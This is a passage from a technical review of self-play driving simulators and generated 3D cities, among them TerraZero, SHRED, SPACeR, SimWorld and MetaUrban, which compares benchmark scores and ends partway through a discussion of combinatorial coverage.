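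Their controllers remained weak in situations that the recordings rarely covered. Roundabouts accounted for 15% of the scenes with the worst collision rates. When the team moved the goals behind the agents in 13 scenes, only 53.5% of agents reached them, compared with 100% in the original versions. Fifteen minutes of extra training on those 13 scenes raised the rate to 100%, though this was measured on the same scenes. Gigaflow places goals at random, so its agents encounter goals in every direction from the start of training and learn U-turns and three-point turns.

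Cornelisse and colleagues tested their agents only among copies of themselves, but a fixed reward seems to do the most harm when agents meet other kinds of drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues' self-play controller, also trained with a simple fixed reward, scored 59 in traffic trained the same way, and between 40 and 47 among IDM cars and the aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. They conclude that such controllers overfit to their training opponents. They did not test whether training with random reward weights avoids the problem.

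The Tartu results suggest that random reward weights alone do not prevent private conventions, because the same network still drives every car. Gigaflow's faulty drivers may have made its policy rely less on cooperation, since other cars might not see the car it was driving. Sisask and colleagues describe no equivalent in their simulation. Gigaflow's ablation study, which removed features to see what each contributed, covered the random rewards and random vehicle responses but not the faulty drivers or the number of maps.

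Neither system trains its controllers to work from sensor data. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) adds camera images to PufferDrive, the simulator the Tartu team used. The extended simulator runs 50,000 agent steps per second on one GPU, about a third of Gigaflow's rate per GPU.

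## TerraZero and SHRED: a generated cast of road users on real street maps

TerraZero takes its maps from recordings of real cities, as nuPlan does, and fills them with randomly drawn road users that learn by self-play, as Gigaflow does. Wu and colleagues at Applied Intuition, which sells simulation software to vehicle makers, published it in July 2026. They object that Gigaflow's streets all come from a few synthetic towns and include nothing like roadworks or a crash site. In October 2026, a team at the company with some of the same members presented SHRED, a method for training pedestrians and cyclists along with cars in TerraZero.

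### What comes from the recording and what the program draws

TerraZero keeps the lanes, road edges, junctions and stop lines from each recording, and which side of the road people drive on. Users can also start vehicles from their recorded positions, but Wu and colleagues did not do this for any controller they report on. Their maps come from about 576,000 Waymo scenes, 262,000 nuPlan scenes and five CARLA towns.

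An episode lasts 25.6 seconds. Before it starts, the program sets the number of vehicles, which can exceed the number in the recording. It places them by rejection sampling and gives each a size, from compact car to bus. To set a vehicle's goal, it follows the lanes forward from the vehicle and picks a random branch at each junction. It hides the goal from 30% of the vehicles, which still have to drive sensibly. Each vehicle also gets its own reward weights, as in Gigaflow, and four multipliers between 0.5 and 1.5 for its accelerator response, steering, maximum acceleration and top speed. Top speeds therefore range from 36 to 108 km/h.

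Users can choose how the traffic lights work. One option follows the standard American signal plan, which never gives conflicting streams of traffic a green light at the same time. Wu and colleagues trained with another, nicknamed the "Christmas controller", which switches the light at each stop line independently after random waits. Two crossing streets can then both have a green light, so a car that enters on green without checking for cross traffic will sometimes crash.

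The last ingredient is a scripted cast, which comes from eight generators:

| Generator | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Car-following vehicles | IDM cars in a default, assertive or cautious mode, which can change during the episode |
| Planning vehicles | Cars that choose among candidate plans in the style of PDM-Closed |
| Parked vehicles | Cars, buses and trucks along the kerb |
| Crash clusters | Collided cars, for example in a rear-end chain or a T-bone |
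| Construction zones | Cones that narrow or close a lane, sometimes with a worker |
| Loose obstacles | Single objects lying off the centre of the lane |
| Crossing pedestrians | People at crosswalks, alone, in packs or in opposing streams |
| Jaywalkers | People who cross in the middle of a block |

Eight generators allow 2⁸ = 256 subsets. Wu and colleagues' default presets combine all eight in one scene instead of spreading training evenly over the subsets, so the variety came mainly from the number and position of the hazards.

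TerraZero does not include emergency vehicles or electric scooters, which Wu and colleagues list as future work. No script moves cyclists, so they appear only when the program replays a recording or the learning network controls them. The controller that Wu and colleagues tested on nuPlan had probably never encountered a cyclist, because it trained without replay and drove only vehicles.

### One junction in two episodes

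This example uses two episodes at a Pittsburgh junction where two streets cross, each with two lanes in each direction. In both episodes, the program happens to start a car in the right-hand lane of the western arm, and the user lets the subset of generators vary. The values below are invented, but TerraZero could draw any of them.

| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles that the network drives | 9 | 22, including two trucks |
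| Our car | Short, with brisk acceleration | Long, with slow steering |
| Its goal | Straight ahead, 80 metres away | Hidden |
| Lights | Western arm green, northern arm red | Western and northern arms both green |
| Generators | Parked vehicles, crossing pedestrians | Construction zone, crash cluster, jaywalkers, car-following vehicles |

In the first episode, the car passes a row of parked vehicles, waits for two people at the crosswalk and drives on. In the second, the car is replaced by a long vehicle. Cones close its lane thirty metres before the junction, so it has to move into the left lane between two IDM cars, one of them in assertive mode. The light is green when it reaches the junction, but a truck is entering from the north, also on green. Past the junction, a crash blocks one lane and someone steps out from beside it.

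Both episodes have the same lanes, crosswalk and kerbs. Neither includes any of the recorded vehicles, so memorising the recording would not help a controller.

### Speed against detail

This much variety is useful only if a simulator can run it billions of times. TerraZero gets its speed by giving a controller the positions, sizes and speeds of up to 20 nearby road users instead of camera images. The simulation runs on the ordinary processor and the neural network on the graphics processor (GPU), and the two share memory so that nothing is copied between them within the program.

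Wu and colleagues compare simulators by agent steps per second, where one step moves one road user forward once. The figures for Waymax and Gigaflow come from those systems' own creators.

| Simulator | Steps per second | GPUs | Road users | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymax | 319,000 | 1 | Vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | Yes |
| PufferDrive | 745,000 | 1 | Vehicles | No |
| TerraZero | 1.3 million | 1 | Vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | Yes |
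| Gigaflow | 530,000 | 8 | Vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | Yes |
| TerraZero | 2.8 million | 8 | Vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | Yes |

TerraZero's speed lead over Gigaflow is smaller than it looks. Gigaflow's training run took a trillion steps in ten days, or almost 1.2 million steps per second. That is more than twice its figure in the table, though the two numbers may count different things. Each Gigaflow step also covers 0.3 seconds of driving, compared with 0.1 for TerraZero. At 1.2 million steps per second, Gigaflow would simulate about 350,000 seconds of driving every second, compared with TerraZero's 280,000. TerraZero's stronger claim is that it runs about as fast with several models of movement and a scripted cast.

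It gives up realism elsewhere by not modelling camera or laser sensors, and Wu and colleagues concede that randomising a car's handling does not fully make up for missing tyre friction, suspension and air resistance. Developers can add cameras afterwards by training a second network to copy the original controller's driving using camera images. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) does this with a controller trained in TerraZero, and *DriveZero* (2026), by a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, does it with the team's own simulator.

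### Scores on val14 and InterPlan

On val14, the set of common nuPlan situations, TerraZero's controller scored 94.19, just ahead of Gigaflow. Two months later, Xiaomi's controller scored 94.25, or 94.53 when it also simulated several possible actions before choosing one. It had trained quite differently, in worlds that started from recorded nuPlan scenes and in which the other cars followed IDM or replayed their recorded paths. The 0.06-point gap between TerraZero's score and Xiaomi's lower one is hardly enough to show which training method is better.

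InterPlan, the set of rare situations built on nuPlan's streets, separates controllers more clearly. TerraZero scored 70.87, and the next best in Wu and colleagues' comparison was SPDM, at 63.66. RAD, a rule-based controller outside that comparison, does slightly better than TerraZero. On a larger version with 335 scenarios instead of 80, TerraZero scored 71.31, so its result does not depend on a few favorable scenarios. Flow Planner, a network that imitates human drivers, scored 61.82 on the larger set.

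Wu and colleagues point out that one trained network achieved both results, whereas SPDM does best with a different setting on each benchmark. But they also set the network's reward and handling inputs for each benchmark, which changes how it drives without retraining. This is a milder form of the tuning they criticise in SPDM.

### Rare events that the designers foresaw

InterPlan's tests include construction zones, accident sites and jaywalkers. TerraZero has a generator for each, and its parked vehicles resemble InterPlan's stopped ones. Wu and colleagues credit the generators for the InterPlan score and write that the benchmark's situations resemble scenes the controller has already practised. They also name InterPlan when they list what Gigaflow's cities lack, so the benchmark may have influenced which generators they built.

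The score is therefore good evidence that the controller handles rare events its designers had thought of, but weak evidence about any others, such as a mattress falling off a lorry. It is still useful, because roadworks and jaywalkers occur on real roads and a carmaker would want its software to have trained on them. Other people also built the InterPlan scenes from recorded traffic, so the controller had not seen those scenes before.

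The drivers in training and testing also overlap, since the other cars in val14 and InterPlan follow IDM, as do some of the cars in TerraZero's training. That may have helped, because Distelzweig and colleagues found that self-play controllers do worse among drivers they did not train with. The Xiaomi team reports that letting its controller drive some of the background cars during training brought little benefit on nuPlan, which it attributes to nuPlan's IDM traffic. It still uses the controller trained this way for real cars.

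Other tests would be more informative. The easiest is to switch off one generator at a time, retrain, and check the matching InterPlan scenes. If a controller trained without jaywalkers still avoids InterPlan's jaywalkers, it has learned something general about people in the road. If it hits them, the original score came from training on that event. Wu and colleagues don't publish separate scores for each kind of scene, so it isn't clear whether their controller improves most on scenes that match a generator. A harder test would have outsiders write new rare events without seeing the list of generators.

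The third test would change the surrounding drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues' benchmark offers eight kinds of traffic, but Wu and colleagues only quote scores from that paper, without running their own controller on the benchmark. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *CounterPlay* on another self-play controller with random reward weights. They report that most failures of a well-trained controller of this kind are timeouts in which it keeps giving way or gets stuck. TerraZero's weakness on the larger InterPlan set looks similar. It scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions, but only 67.1 for progress along the route.

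### Training on one set of streets and driving on another

Wu and colleagues also tested how much the choice of streets matters by training five controllers in the same way on different maps: Waymo's, all of nuPlan's, those of nuPlan's American cities, those of Las Vegas alone, and CARLA's five towns. They then tested each controller, without further training, on Waymo's scenes and in each of nuPlan's four cities. They measured the realism of the simulated vehicles on WOSAC's scale and gave each controller a safety score, which takes the worst of four results: collisions, leaving the road, driving against traffic, and coming too close to a crash. Each combination of training source and test location used about 100 scenarios.

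| Difference between the highest and lowest average | Realism | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Among the five training sources | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| Among the test locations | 0.076 | About 0.29 |

The controllers' scores depended far more on where they were tested than on where they were trained. Every controller had a safety score of around 0.54 in Las Vegas, including the one trained only there, and about 0.82 or 0.83 in the other three nuPlan cities. In Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left, the controller trained on American streets had a realism score of 0.747, even though its training included no left-hand traffic. A controller trained in Singapore scored 0.748.

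A hundred scenarios are too few to detect a small home advantage. If each scenario were pass or fail and a controller passed 80%, chance alone would move its score by about four percentage points either way. The study can rule out only a large advantage, like the one nuPlan's creators found for a controller trained on Las Vegas. Some differences between cities may also come from the maps. Wu and colleagues report that the road edges in their converted maps of Boston and Pittsburgh are so inaccurate that even recorded human drivers appear to leave the road. They attribute low realism in both cities to these errors, but Pittsburgh had the highest realism of any city, so the errors can explain low realism only in Boston.

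All five controllers met the same mix of road users, generated by the same rules, so the study tests them on new streets but not on held-out agent mixes. It supports Wu and colleagues' view that how traffic is generated matters more than the number of maps, but it cannot show what happens when the rules for generating traffic change.

Independent work suggests that generated traffic helps a controller move to a new city. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) started with a controller that had learned by imitating drivers in Boston. In Singapore it reached its goal in 42% of cases. After self-play on Singapore's map, with randomly placed vehicles and no recordings of local drivers, its success rate rose to over 90% and its realism score rose from 0.679 to about 0.765. Unlike Wu and colleagues' American controller, this one had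 the Singapore map during its additional training. It had also first learned by imitation, which may be why it needed the map.

### How SHRED varies the mix

In the planner version of TerraZero, the network drives only vehicles, and scripts move the pedestrians. *SHRED* ("Self-Play for Heterogeneous Road-Users without Expert Demonstrations"; Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together, starting from random behaviour and using no human examples. All three share a network for perceiving their surroundings, but each type has its own memory and its own component for choosing actions.

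| | Vehicle | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Steers like a car | Can stop at once and turn on the spot; at most 3 m/s | Steers like a bicycle; top speed 7 to 13 m/s |
| Possible actions | 12 | 50 | 49 |
| Starting place | Lane | Crosswalk or road edge | Lane |
| Goal | Further along the lanes | 10 to 30 metres away, across a crosswalk or along the road edge | 20 to 60 metres along the lanes |
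| Special rewards | Lane keeping; double penalty for hitting a pedestrian | Penalty for being on the road outside a crosswalk | Bonus for riding near the edge of the lane |

To generate an episode, the program first draws the scene. It then makes six draws for each agent, which set its starting point, destination, size, handling, reward weights and whether its goal is hidden. Each of these draws uses a distribution specific to that kind of agent. The probability of the episode is the probability of the scene multiplied by the probabilities of all the agent draws. A city with 16 vehicles, 8 cyclists and 64 pedestrians therefore takes one draw for the scene and 528 for its agents.

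A tester can therefore change the cyclists without changing anything else, and can ask for mixes that recordings rarely contain, such as a junction full of bicycles. The drawback is that the formula has no term for the ways real road users depend on one another, such as children leaving school together or cyclists following one another. The only link between agents at the start is that the program redraws any agent that would begin in a collision.

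The rewards also limit what the pedestrians do. Chang, Wu and colleagues want them to jaywalk occasionally, but set a penalty of between 0.5 and 2 for each second on the road outside a crosswalk. Crossing a seven-metre street at walking pace takes about five seconds, which incurs a penalty of 2.5 to 10, while the reward for reaching a goal is 1. Jaywalking will therefore rarely increase a pedestrian's total reward, and SHRED's learned pedestrians probably jaywalk less than TerraZero's scripted ones.

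One experiment does change the mix on purpose, raising the number of pedestrians from 64 to 1,024 while keeping 16 vehicles and 8 cyclists. As the crowd grew, more pedestrians walked close together and in the same direction, although no reward encouraged it. The comparison pedestrians stood still, which may exaggerate the effect, because people walking along the same pavements would line up to some extent even if they ignored each other. The experiment measured only the crowd, not whether a car could still drive safely through it.

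### What the mixed training changed

On the 2023 version of WOSAC, SHRED scored 0.631 for realism and Gigaflow 0.619. A homogeneous version of SHRED, which treats all road users alike, scored 0.604. From this Chang, Wu and colleagues conclude that the advantage over Gigaflow comes from modelling each kind separately. A further comparison on the 2024 version, which uses a different scale, changes one part at a time:

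| Version | All | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SHRED | 0.721 | 0.742 | 0.724 | 0.672 |
| Everyone moves like a pedestrian | 0.718 | 0.739 | 0.723 | 0.665 |
| Everyone has a vehicle's rewards | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.711 | 0.663 |
| Both, with one shared network | 0.686 | 0.699 | 0.708 | 0.668 |

The first two changes reduce overall realism by 0.003 and 0.007 when made separately. The last version combines them and also merges the separate parts of the network, and it reduces realism by 0.035, mostly among vehicles. The extra loss is therefore hard to attribute, and some of the benefit may come from giving each kind of road user its own part of the network rather than its own movement or rewards.

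On the 2023 test, SHRED is also no more realistic than its predecessor, a version of TerraZero's network that Wu and colleagues trained to control all three kinds of road user, each with its own movement and rewards. Both score 0.632, although SHRED adds a memory and other refinements.

For driving, the team compared SHRED with a controller that trained on the same maps with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists.

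| Controller | InterPlan, 80 scenarios | InterPlan, 335 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| SHRED | 67.50 | 70.14 |
| SHRED, vehicles only | 54.19 | 66.65 |
| TerraZero | 70.87 | 71.31 |

Training alongside pedestrians and cyclists that also learn raised the controller's score by 13 points on the smaller set and 3.5 on the larger. If the 80 scenarios are part of the 335, the two controllers differ by only about 0.4 points on the remaining 255. Chang, Wu and colleagues suggest that the smaller set concentrates difficult encounters with other road users, which would explain the larger gain there. With ten scenarios of each type, chance could also have contributed.

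The TerraZero row does not appear in SHRED's tables, although the two papers share several authors. TerraZero's result complicates the conclusion, because its controller also learned to drive only vehicles, among scripted pedestrians, and still did better than SHRED. The mixture of learning road users clearly helped within SHRED's recipe, but a varied set of scripted road users seems to work at least as well for InterPlan. Chang, Wu and colleagues do not say whether their training scenes also contained cones and crashed cars, so the two results are hard to reconcile.

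### Self-play anchored to human driving

Self-play can also use human data without copying it outright. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025), also from Applied Intuition, starts with a large model trained on Waymo's recordings to predict human movements. At every step of self-play, this reference model estimates how likely a person would be to take each of 200 short movements. The further the controller's own probabilities are from these estimates, the more reward it loses.

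The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums p · ln(p/q) over all movements, where p is the controller's probability and q is the reference model's. For example, if the only movements are braking and going, and the controller gives each a probability of 0.5 while the reference model gives braking 0.9 and going 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It is zero when the two agree exactly.

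Wu and colleagues compared the result, SPACeR, with TerraZero on the 2024 WOSAC test:

| | SPACeR | TerraZero |
|---|---|---|
| Realism of vehicles | 0.741 | 0.740 |
| Realism of pedestrians and cyclists | 0.729 | 0.688 |
| Vehicle collision rate | 0.036 | 0.006 |

For vehicles, human data no longer gives an advantage in realism, and TerraZero's vehicles collide less. Human data still makes pedestrians and cyclists more realistic, probably because it is easier to specify a good driver's goals than a pedestrian's. SPACeR's reference model need not be very good, since one with a realism of only 0.636 still produced a controller that scored 0.732. SPACeR is also fast because it needs the large model only during training. The finished controller simulates about 212 scenarios per second on one GPU, against 22.5 for the kind of model used to train it.

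Robustness tests need to cover agent mixes that are rare in recordings. TerraZero and SHRED can simulate such a mix without recordings of it, but nobody can then check whether the behaviour is realistic. SPACeR has a reference model for every situation, but in unusual situations that model's output is only a guess.

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues did try their traffic as a testing tool, scoring 38 driving programs in SPACeR's traffic, in replayed traffic and in traffic from the larger model. SPACeR's scores agreed least with those from replay, which the researchers interpret as a sign that its road users react more. That is plausible, since replayed cars run into a car that brakes unexpectedly. But noisy scores would also agree less with replay, so a comparison with results from real roads would be more convincing.

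### Outside checks

All three systems come from one company with a commercial interest in simulation, and no independent team seems to have rerun the TerraZero or SHRED experiments by early December 2026. *TerraTransfer++* trains in TerraZero on nuPlan's maps but does not check the simulator's published scores. It keeps most of Gigaflow's rewards and adds a penalty for excessive lane changes, which suggests that controllers trained without it change lanes too often.

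Independent results on the general method are mixed. Xiaomi's controller reached 94 on val14 by trial and error, without imitating anyone. Sisask and colleagues tried to repeat Gigaflow's approach but fell far short of its CARLA scores, so following a published method of this kind does not guarantee the published result. Because val14 and InterPlan are public, outsiders with access to TerraZero's trained network could check both of its scores without training anything.

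## SimWorld and MetaUrban: generated three-dimensional cities

TerraZero gives a controller the positions of nearby road users as numbers, so it cannot test whether a camera-based system would notice a cyclist behind a parked van. SimWorld and MetaUrban generate three-dimensional cities, with buildings, benches and people that a simulated camera can film. Rather than cars, most of their ego agents are delivery robots, robot dogs, wheelchairs or language models that play couriers, which spend most of their time on pavements.

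### How SimWorld builds a city

SimWorld runs on Unreal Engine 5, a commercial game engine. Ren, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *SimWorld*, offer more than 100 hand-made scenes and a generator that produces as many new cities as a user wants. Much the same team describes the generator in more detail in *SimWorld-Robotics* (Zhuang, Ren and colleagues, 2025). It works in four stages:

1. **Roads.** The program lays a few initial roads and lets the network grow from them like a tree. A queue ranks the possible extensions so that the network neither runs on in one direction nor branches everywhere. The program then attaches loose road ends to the network and checks that the junctions make sense.
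2. **Buildings.** Along each side of every road, the program samples positions and orientations and discards any building that would overlap something else. It then fills the gaps near junctions and road ends with whatever buildings fit.
3. **Street furniture.** The program scatters trees, benches, road cones and parked vehicles around the buildings and along the pavements. It relaxes the overlap checks here to save time, so a bench may end up partly inside a tree.
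4. **Traffic.** The program places a waypoint at each corner of every junction and one every 17 metres along the roads between them. It then draws a chain of connected waypoints for each vehicle and pedestrian to follow.

Attaching loose ends probably closes some loops, which MetaDrive's joined blocks cannot form.

The user sets the number and length of the streets, the density of buildings, the numbers of vehicles and pedestrians, and the shares of different objects, such as 10% trees and 5% tables and chairs. The rest is random. Users can also edit a finished city in plain English. If they ask for a red sports car next to the hospital, a language model looks up the hospital in the city's inventory and puts a matching car there, or has another model create one. *Imagine a City* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training language models to write the layout of a block and the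 look of its buildings as short programs.

The background traffic is much simpler than the scenery. Nobody jaywalks or runs a red light unless a user scripts it. Vehicles and pedestrians enter a junction only if the light is green and will stay green for more than 15 seconds. Real drivers also use the last 15 seconds of a green light, so a robot trained in this traffic might learn to expect cars to stop much earlier than real ones do.

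### Pavements for delivery robots and wheelchairs

*MetaUrban* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps MetaDrive's block-based roads and adds the space beside them. It divides a pavement into up to four zones: one for buildings, one for the frontage, a clear zone for walking and a furnishing zone for things such as poles and benches. The program picks one of seven templates, which combine the zones differently, and draws the width of each zone from a range based on an international street design guide. It places poles, trees and signs at regular intervals, bins and potted plants at random within their zones, and clutter such as bags and drink cans anywhere.

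To decide which objects belong on a street, MetaUrban used a language model to describe what appears in 25,000 street photographs from 50 countries, then added objects from image datasets and urban design handbooks. It used the resulting 1,215 descriptions to find 10,000 three-dimensional models in public collections. The photographs show local differences, such as the many road cones in Japan and metal gates in Brazil.

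MetaUrban creates its pedestrians from 1,100 human figures and 2,314 movements, including dancing and exercising. Cyclists, skateboarders, scooter riders, wheelchair users and other robots share the pavement with them. The user sets the crowd density, and the program randomly picks a start and a destination for each agent. The ORCA algorithm plans paths that avoid collisions, and the Push and Rotate algorithm resolves standoffs on narrow pavements.

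MetaUrban plans these paths in advance, so its pedestrians do not respond to the robot. Its successor, URBAN-SIM, plans paths on the GPU and adjusts each pedestrian's path during the simulation as the robot comes near (Wu, He and colleagues, *Towards Autonomous Micromobility through Scalable Urban Simulation*). URBAN-SIM generates a scene by joining street blocks, dividing the ground into zones, shaping the terrain (flat ground, stairs, slopes and rough surfaces) and placing objects from a library of more than 15,000.

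The machine also affects the results. MetaUrban trained a separate controller for each of several machines in a task with static obstacles. A delivery robot with a top speed of 30 km/h succeeded on 47% of straight streets, and capping its speed at 10 km/h raised this to 62%. An electric wheelchair succeeded on only 13%. Its limited steering probably explains much of the difference. The wheelchair's front wheels could turn by at most 5 degrees, compared with 40 for the delivery robot, and limiting the delivery robot's steering to 10 degrees cut its success rate to 17%.

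### Success against the number and variety of scenes

The MetaUrban dataset has 12,800 training scenes and 1,000 test scenes, each with one to three street blocks. Another 100 "unseen" scenes use a pavement template, objects and walking paths that never occur in training.

Both teams varied the number of training scenes in a task with static obstacles only:

| Simulator | Fewest training scenes | Success | Most training scenes | Success |
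|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaUrban | 5 | 12% | 1,000 | 46% |
| URBAN-SIM | 1 | 5.1% | 1,024 | 83.2% |

The two rows come from different robots and scenes, so only the rise within each row is meaningful. The rise is large in both, which agrees with MetaDrive's results on the number of maps.

URBAN-SIM's result also depends on how it assigns scenes during training. The simulator trains 256 copies of a robot at once, and the usual method puts them all in the same scene. Giving each copy its own scene improved performance by more than 26% in relative terms for the same number of training steps.

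Training on more scenes from one set of generation rules does not fully prepare a controller for scenes from another. A controller trained with PPO on the full MetaUrban set succeeded in 66% of test scenes and 49% of unseen ones. The unseen set is small enough for chance to move a score by ten points either way, but the 17-point drop is too large to be due to chance. A controller trained with a version of PPO that limits collisions succeeded in 60% of scenes in both sets. When pedestrians and other moving agents were added, PPO's success rate fell to 34% on the test set and 24% on the unseen set.

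### Couriers in SimWorld

In SimWorld's main experiment, 20 couriers compete for delivery orders in one city. They bid for orders, collect and deliver them, and can share an order or buy a scooter or an energy drink. A language model makes these decisions, while an ordinary program moves the couriers. In each run, the same model controls all 20 couriers for 5,000 steps, and Ren and colleagues repeated every run three times.

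DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most, with average profits of 69.5 and 69.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged only 42.4, but its profits varied far less from run to run. GPT-4o mini earned nothing and completed no orders. The most profitable models also made strange decisions. Some bid too much for orders that paid little, and some emptied their accounts to buy scooters and then left them unused.

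This experiment tests business sense more than robustness to new surroundings. Every run uses the same generated map, and the team turned off the graphics to save time, so neither the variety of cities nor their realistic appearance affected the results.

### Robots that follow directions

SimWorld-Robotics does use the cameras and many cities. In its navigation test, a robot dog receives instructions such as "turn left at the intersection", each with a picture of what it should see after following it. The robot gets the next instruction only when it correctly reports that it has finished the current one, and a false report ends the task. A task has two to four instructions and covers about 500 metres. Zhuang and colleagues generated 200 tasks in 100 cities without traffic or obstacles, and 200 in 100 other cities with both.

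| Model, without traffic | Tasks completed | Instructions completed | Distance covered towards the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 8.3% | 46% | 39% |
| o3 | 5.0% | 43% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, after extra training | 4.0% | 52% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 37% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 33% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, before extra training | 0% | 17% | 8% |

The extra training consisted of 200 ideal routes through 100 other generated cities. It made a small model better than much larger ones at following single instructions, which is good evidence that generated cities are useful for training. The differences in the first column mean little, because the margin of error around the 4% runs from 1% to 13%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

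Just over half of the failures on the way to a junction came from misjudging the distance to it, and another 28% came from not noticing it. At the destination, the most common mistake was failing to recognise a building from a different angle. Zhuang and colleagues add that the robot dog's low viewpoint makes junctions harder to see.

On streets with traffic, Gemini 2.5 Flash collided with moving agents about 4 times per task, compared with 10 for GPT-4o, but committed almost 8 red-light violations, compared with 3. It noticed the lights, but often froze when it saw a red one, even if it was already in the middle of the junction.

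In a second test, two robots start an average of 576 metres apart and must find each other. Only one has a map and pictures of 20 landmarks. The other describes what it sees, and the first works out where that is and sends directions to a meeting place. GPT-4o succeeded in 33% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL 72B in 11%. When a perfect route planner replaced the spoken directions, GPT-4o's success rate rose to 65% according to the results table, though the paper's text gives 52%. Either figure suggests that many failures come from putting a route into words and following it. The robots agree on a plan only once, so a wrong turn is hard to correct.

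### Changes in the agent mix

None of these experiments tests a held-out mix of road users. SimWorld-Robotics holds out about a third of its building types, and MetaUrban's unseen set changes the pavement, the objects and the paths people take.

SimWorld-Robotics varies the agents by testing models on empty streets and on streets with traffic. GPT-4o completed 33% of instructions on empty streets and 34% with traffic, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 37% to 32%. Both models failed so often on empty streets that traffic had little room to lower their scores, so these small changes do not show that the models are robust to traffic.

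In URBAN-SIM, a four-legged robot succeeded in 76% of scenes with static obstacles and 77% of scenes with pedestrians and cyclists. But the team trained a separate controller for each task. Running the static-scene controller among pedestrians would be a simple test of a changed agent mix, and the simulator already supports it.

SimWorld's courier experiments come closest to showing that an agent's results depend on the other agents. In a second experiment, 12 language models each controlled two couriers in the same city. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Qwen3-32B had earned about a third as much as the leaders when each model competed only with copies of itself, but they now won the most head-to-head contests for orders because they bid low. Low bids can win orders without making a profit, and the rules also differed, since a courier could now hold only one order at a time. Still, this advantage could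 not have appeared in a test where every agent ran the same program.

### What cameras add and what they cost

Realistic images let a tester change what the ego agent sees while everyone's movements stay the same. For example, SimWorld can show the same street in sunshine, rain and fog. LogiCity's icons vary how an ambulance looks from above, but they don't show fog or a van hiding a pedestrian from a camera at knee height.

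In MetaUrban, a controller's success depended heavily on its sensor. On unseen scenes, controllers succeeded 88% of the time with lidar, which measures distances with a laser, 60% with a depth camera and 54% with an ordinary colour camera. The colour camera also led to three times as many collisions as lidar. Only the ranking is reliable, because the paper elsewhere reports 49% for a lidar controller on unseen scenes. A simulator that gave controllers exact positions would hide these differences between sensors.

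Judging distances and interpreting vague instructions seem to be bigger problems than recognition, however. Zhuang and colleagues normally gave GPT-4o a second image in which the simulator had correctly colour-coded every building, tree and road. Without it, the share of completed instructions fell only from 34% to 32% on 50 tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Rendering three-dimensional cities slows simulation. On one Nvidia L40S graphics card, SimWorld-Robotics runs two cities at 60 frames per second each, while URBAN-SIM reaches 1,800 to 2,600 frames per second with colour and depth cameras. A billion frames would therefore take SimWorld-Robotics about 96 days and URBAN-SIM about five or six. TerraZero simulates a billion steps in 13 minutes, though each step yields a few numbers instead of an image. Self-play at Gigaflow's scale of a trillion steps is impractical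 on one card with either three-dimensional simulator.

Language models are also slow. Zhuang and colleagues left o3 and o3-pro out of the test with traffic because the models responded too slowly to avoid moving cars.

### Generated cities or one real district

EmbodiedCity, a simulator from 2024, reproduces the buildings and roads of a real business district in Beijing instead of generating a fictional city. The argument for copying a real place is that researchers can check simulated results against it. Fremont and colleagues could compare simulated near misses with real ones only because they had copied an actual test site. Ren and colleagues give EmbodiedCity their top mark for physical and social realism, the same as SimWorld's, but Zhuang and colleagues do not count EmbodiedCity's images as photorealistic.

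The evidence from driving partly supports the critics of generated cities, since controllers trained on MetaDrive's joined blocks did poorly on real streets. But a controller trained in a single rebuilt district can memorise it, and nuPlan's Las Vegas controller shows how badly skills learned in one real city can transfer to another. A rebuilt district therefore suits a company testing whether its robot can work there, while generated cities suit a company that does not yet know where its robot will go.

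In *UrbanVerse*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) turn city-tour videos from the internet into simulated scenes, arguing that hand-made scenes are too few and generated ones miss the complexity of real streets. They report a success rate 6.3% higher than earlier methods in simulation and 30.1% higher on real robots without further training. One robot completed a 300-metre trip through a real city with two human interventions. The choice of scenes may not explain all of the advantage, but it was almost five times as large on real streets as in simulation, so a tester working only in simulation would have seen little reason to prefer the video-based scenes.

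## How coverage is counted and what a pass rate over generated cities shows

The 605 versions of one right turn contained little variety, and a large number of generated cities can have the same fault.

Reported coverage depends on whether a tester counts mixes of agents or pairs of kinds. Suppose each city has twelve agents of up to eight kinds (cars, buses, trucks, ambulances, police cars, pedestrians, cyclists and scooter riders), and a mix is the number of agents of each kind. Each mix corresponds to one way of arranging twelve dots and seven dividers in a row, where the dots are agents and the dividers separate the kinds, so there are C(19,7) = 50,388 mixes. But eight kinds form only 28 pairs of different kinds, and a single city with at least one agent of each kind covers all 28. Even 5,000 cities with different mixes cover less than a tenth of the mixes.

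Two agents in the same city may also never meet. If each pair of agent kinds has a 5% chance of meeting during one run, the tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance that the ambulance meets the cyclist at least once. If the meetings are also independent, it takes about 123 runs for a 95% chance that all 28 pairs have met. Counting encounters therefore makes more sense than counting lists of agents. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) describes such a measure, situation coverage, which tracks the situations that have occurred and how often the simulator generated each.

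### Pairs, triples and t-way coverage

Software testers have a general method for counting combinations. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* defines total t-way coverage as

(combinations of values of t variables that occur in the tests) / (all valid combinations of values of t variables)

With t = 2 it measures pairs, and with t = 3 triples. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, give an example with four tests of four yes-or-no variables. If each variable stands for the presence of one kind of agent, their tests become four cities:

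| City | Ambulance | Bus | Cyclist | Pedestrian |
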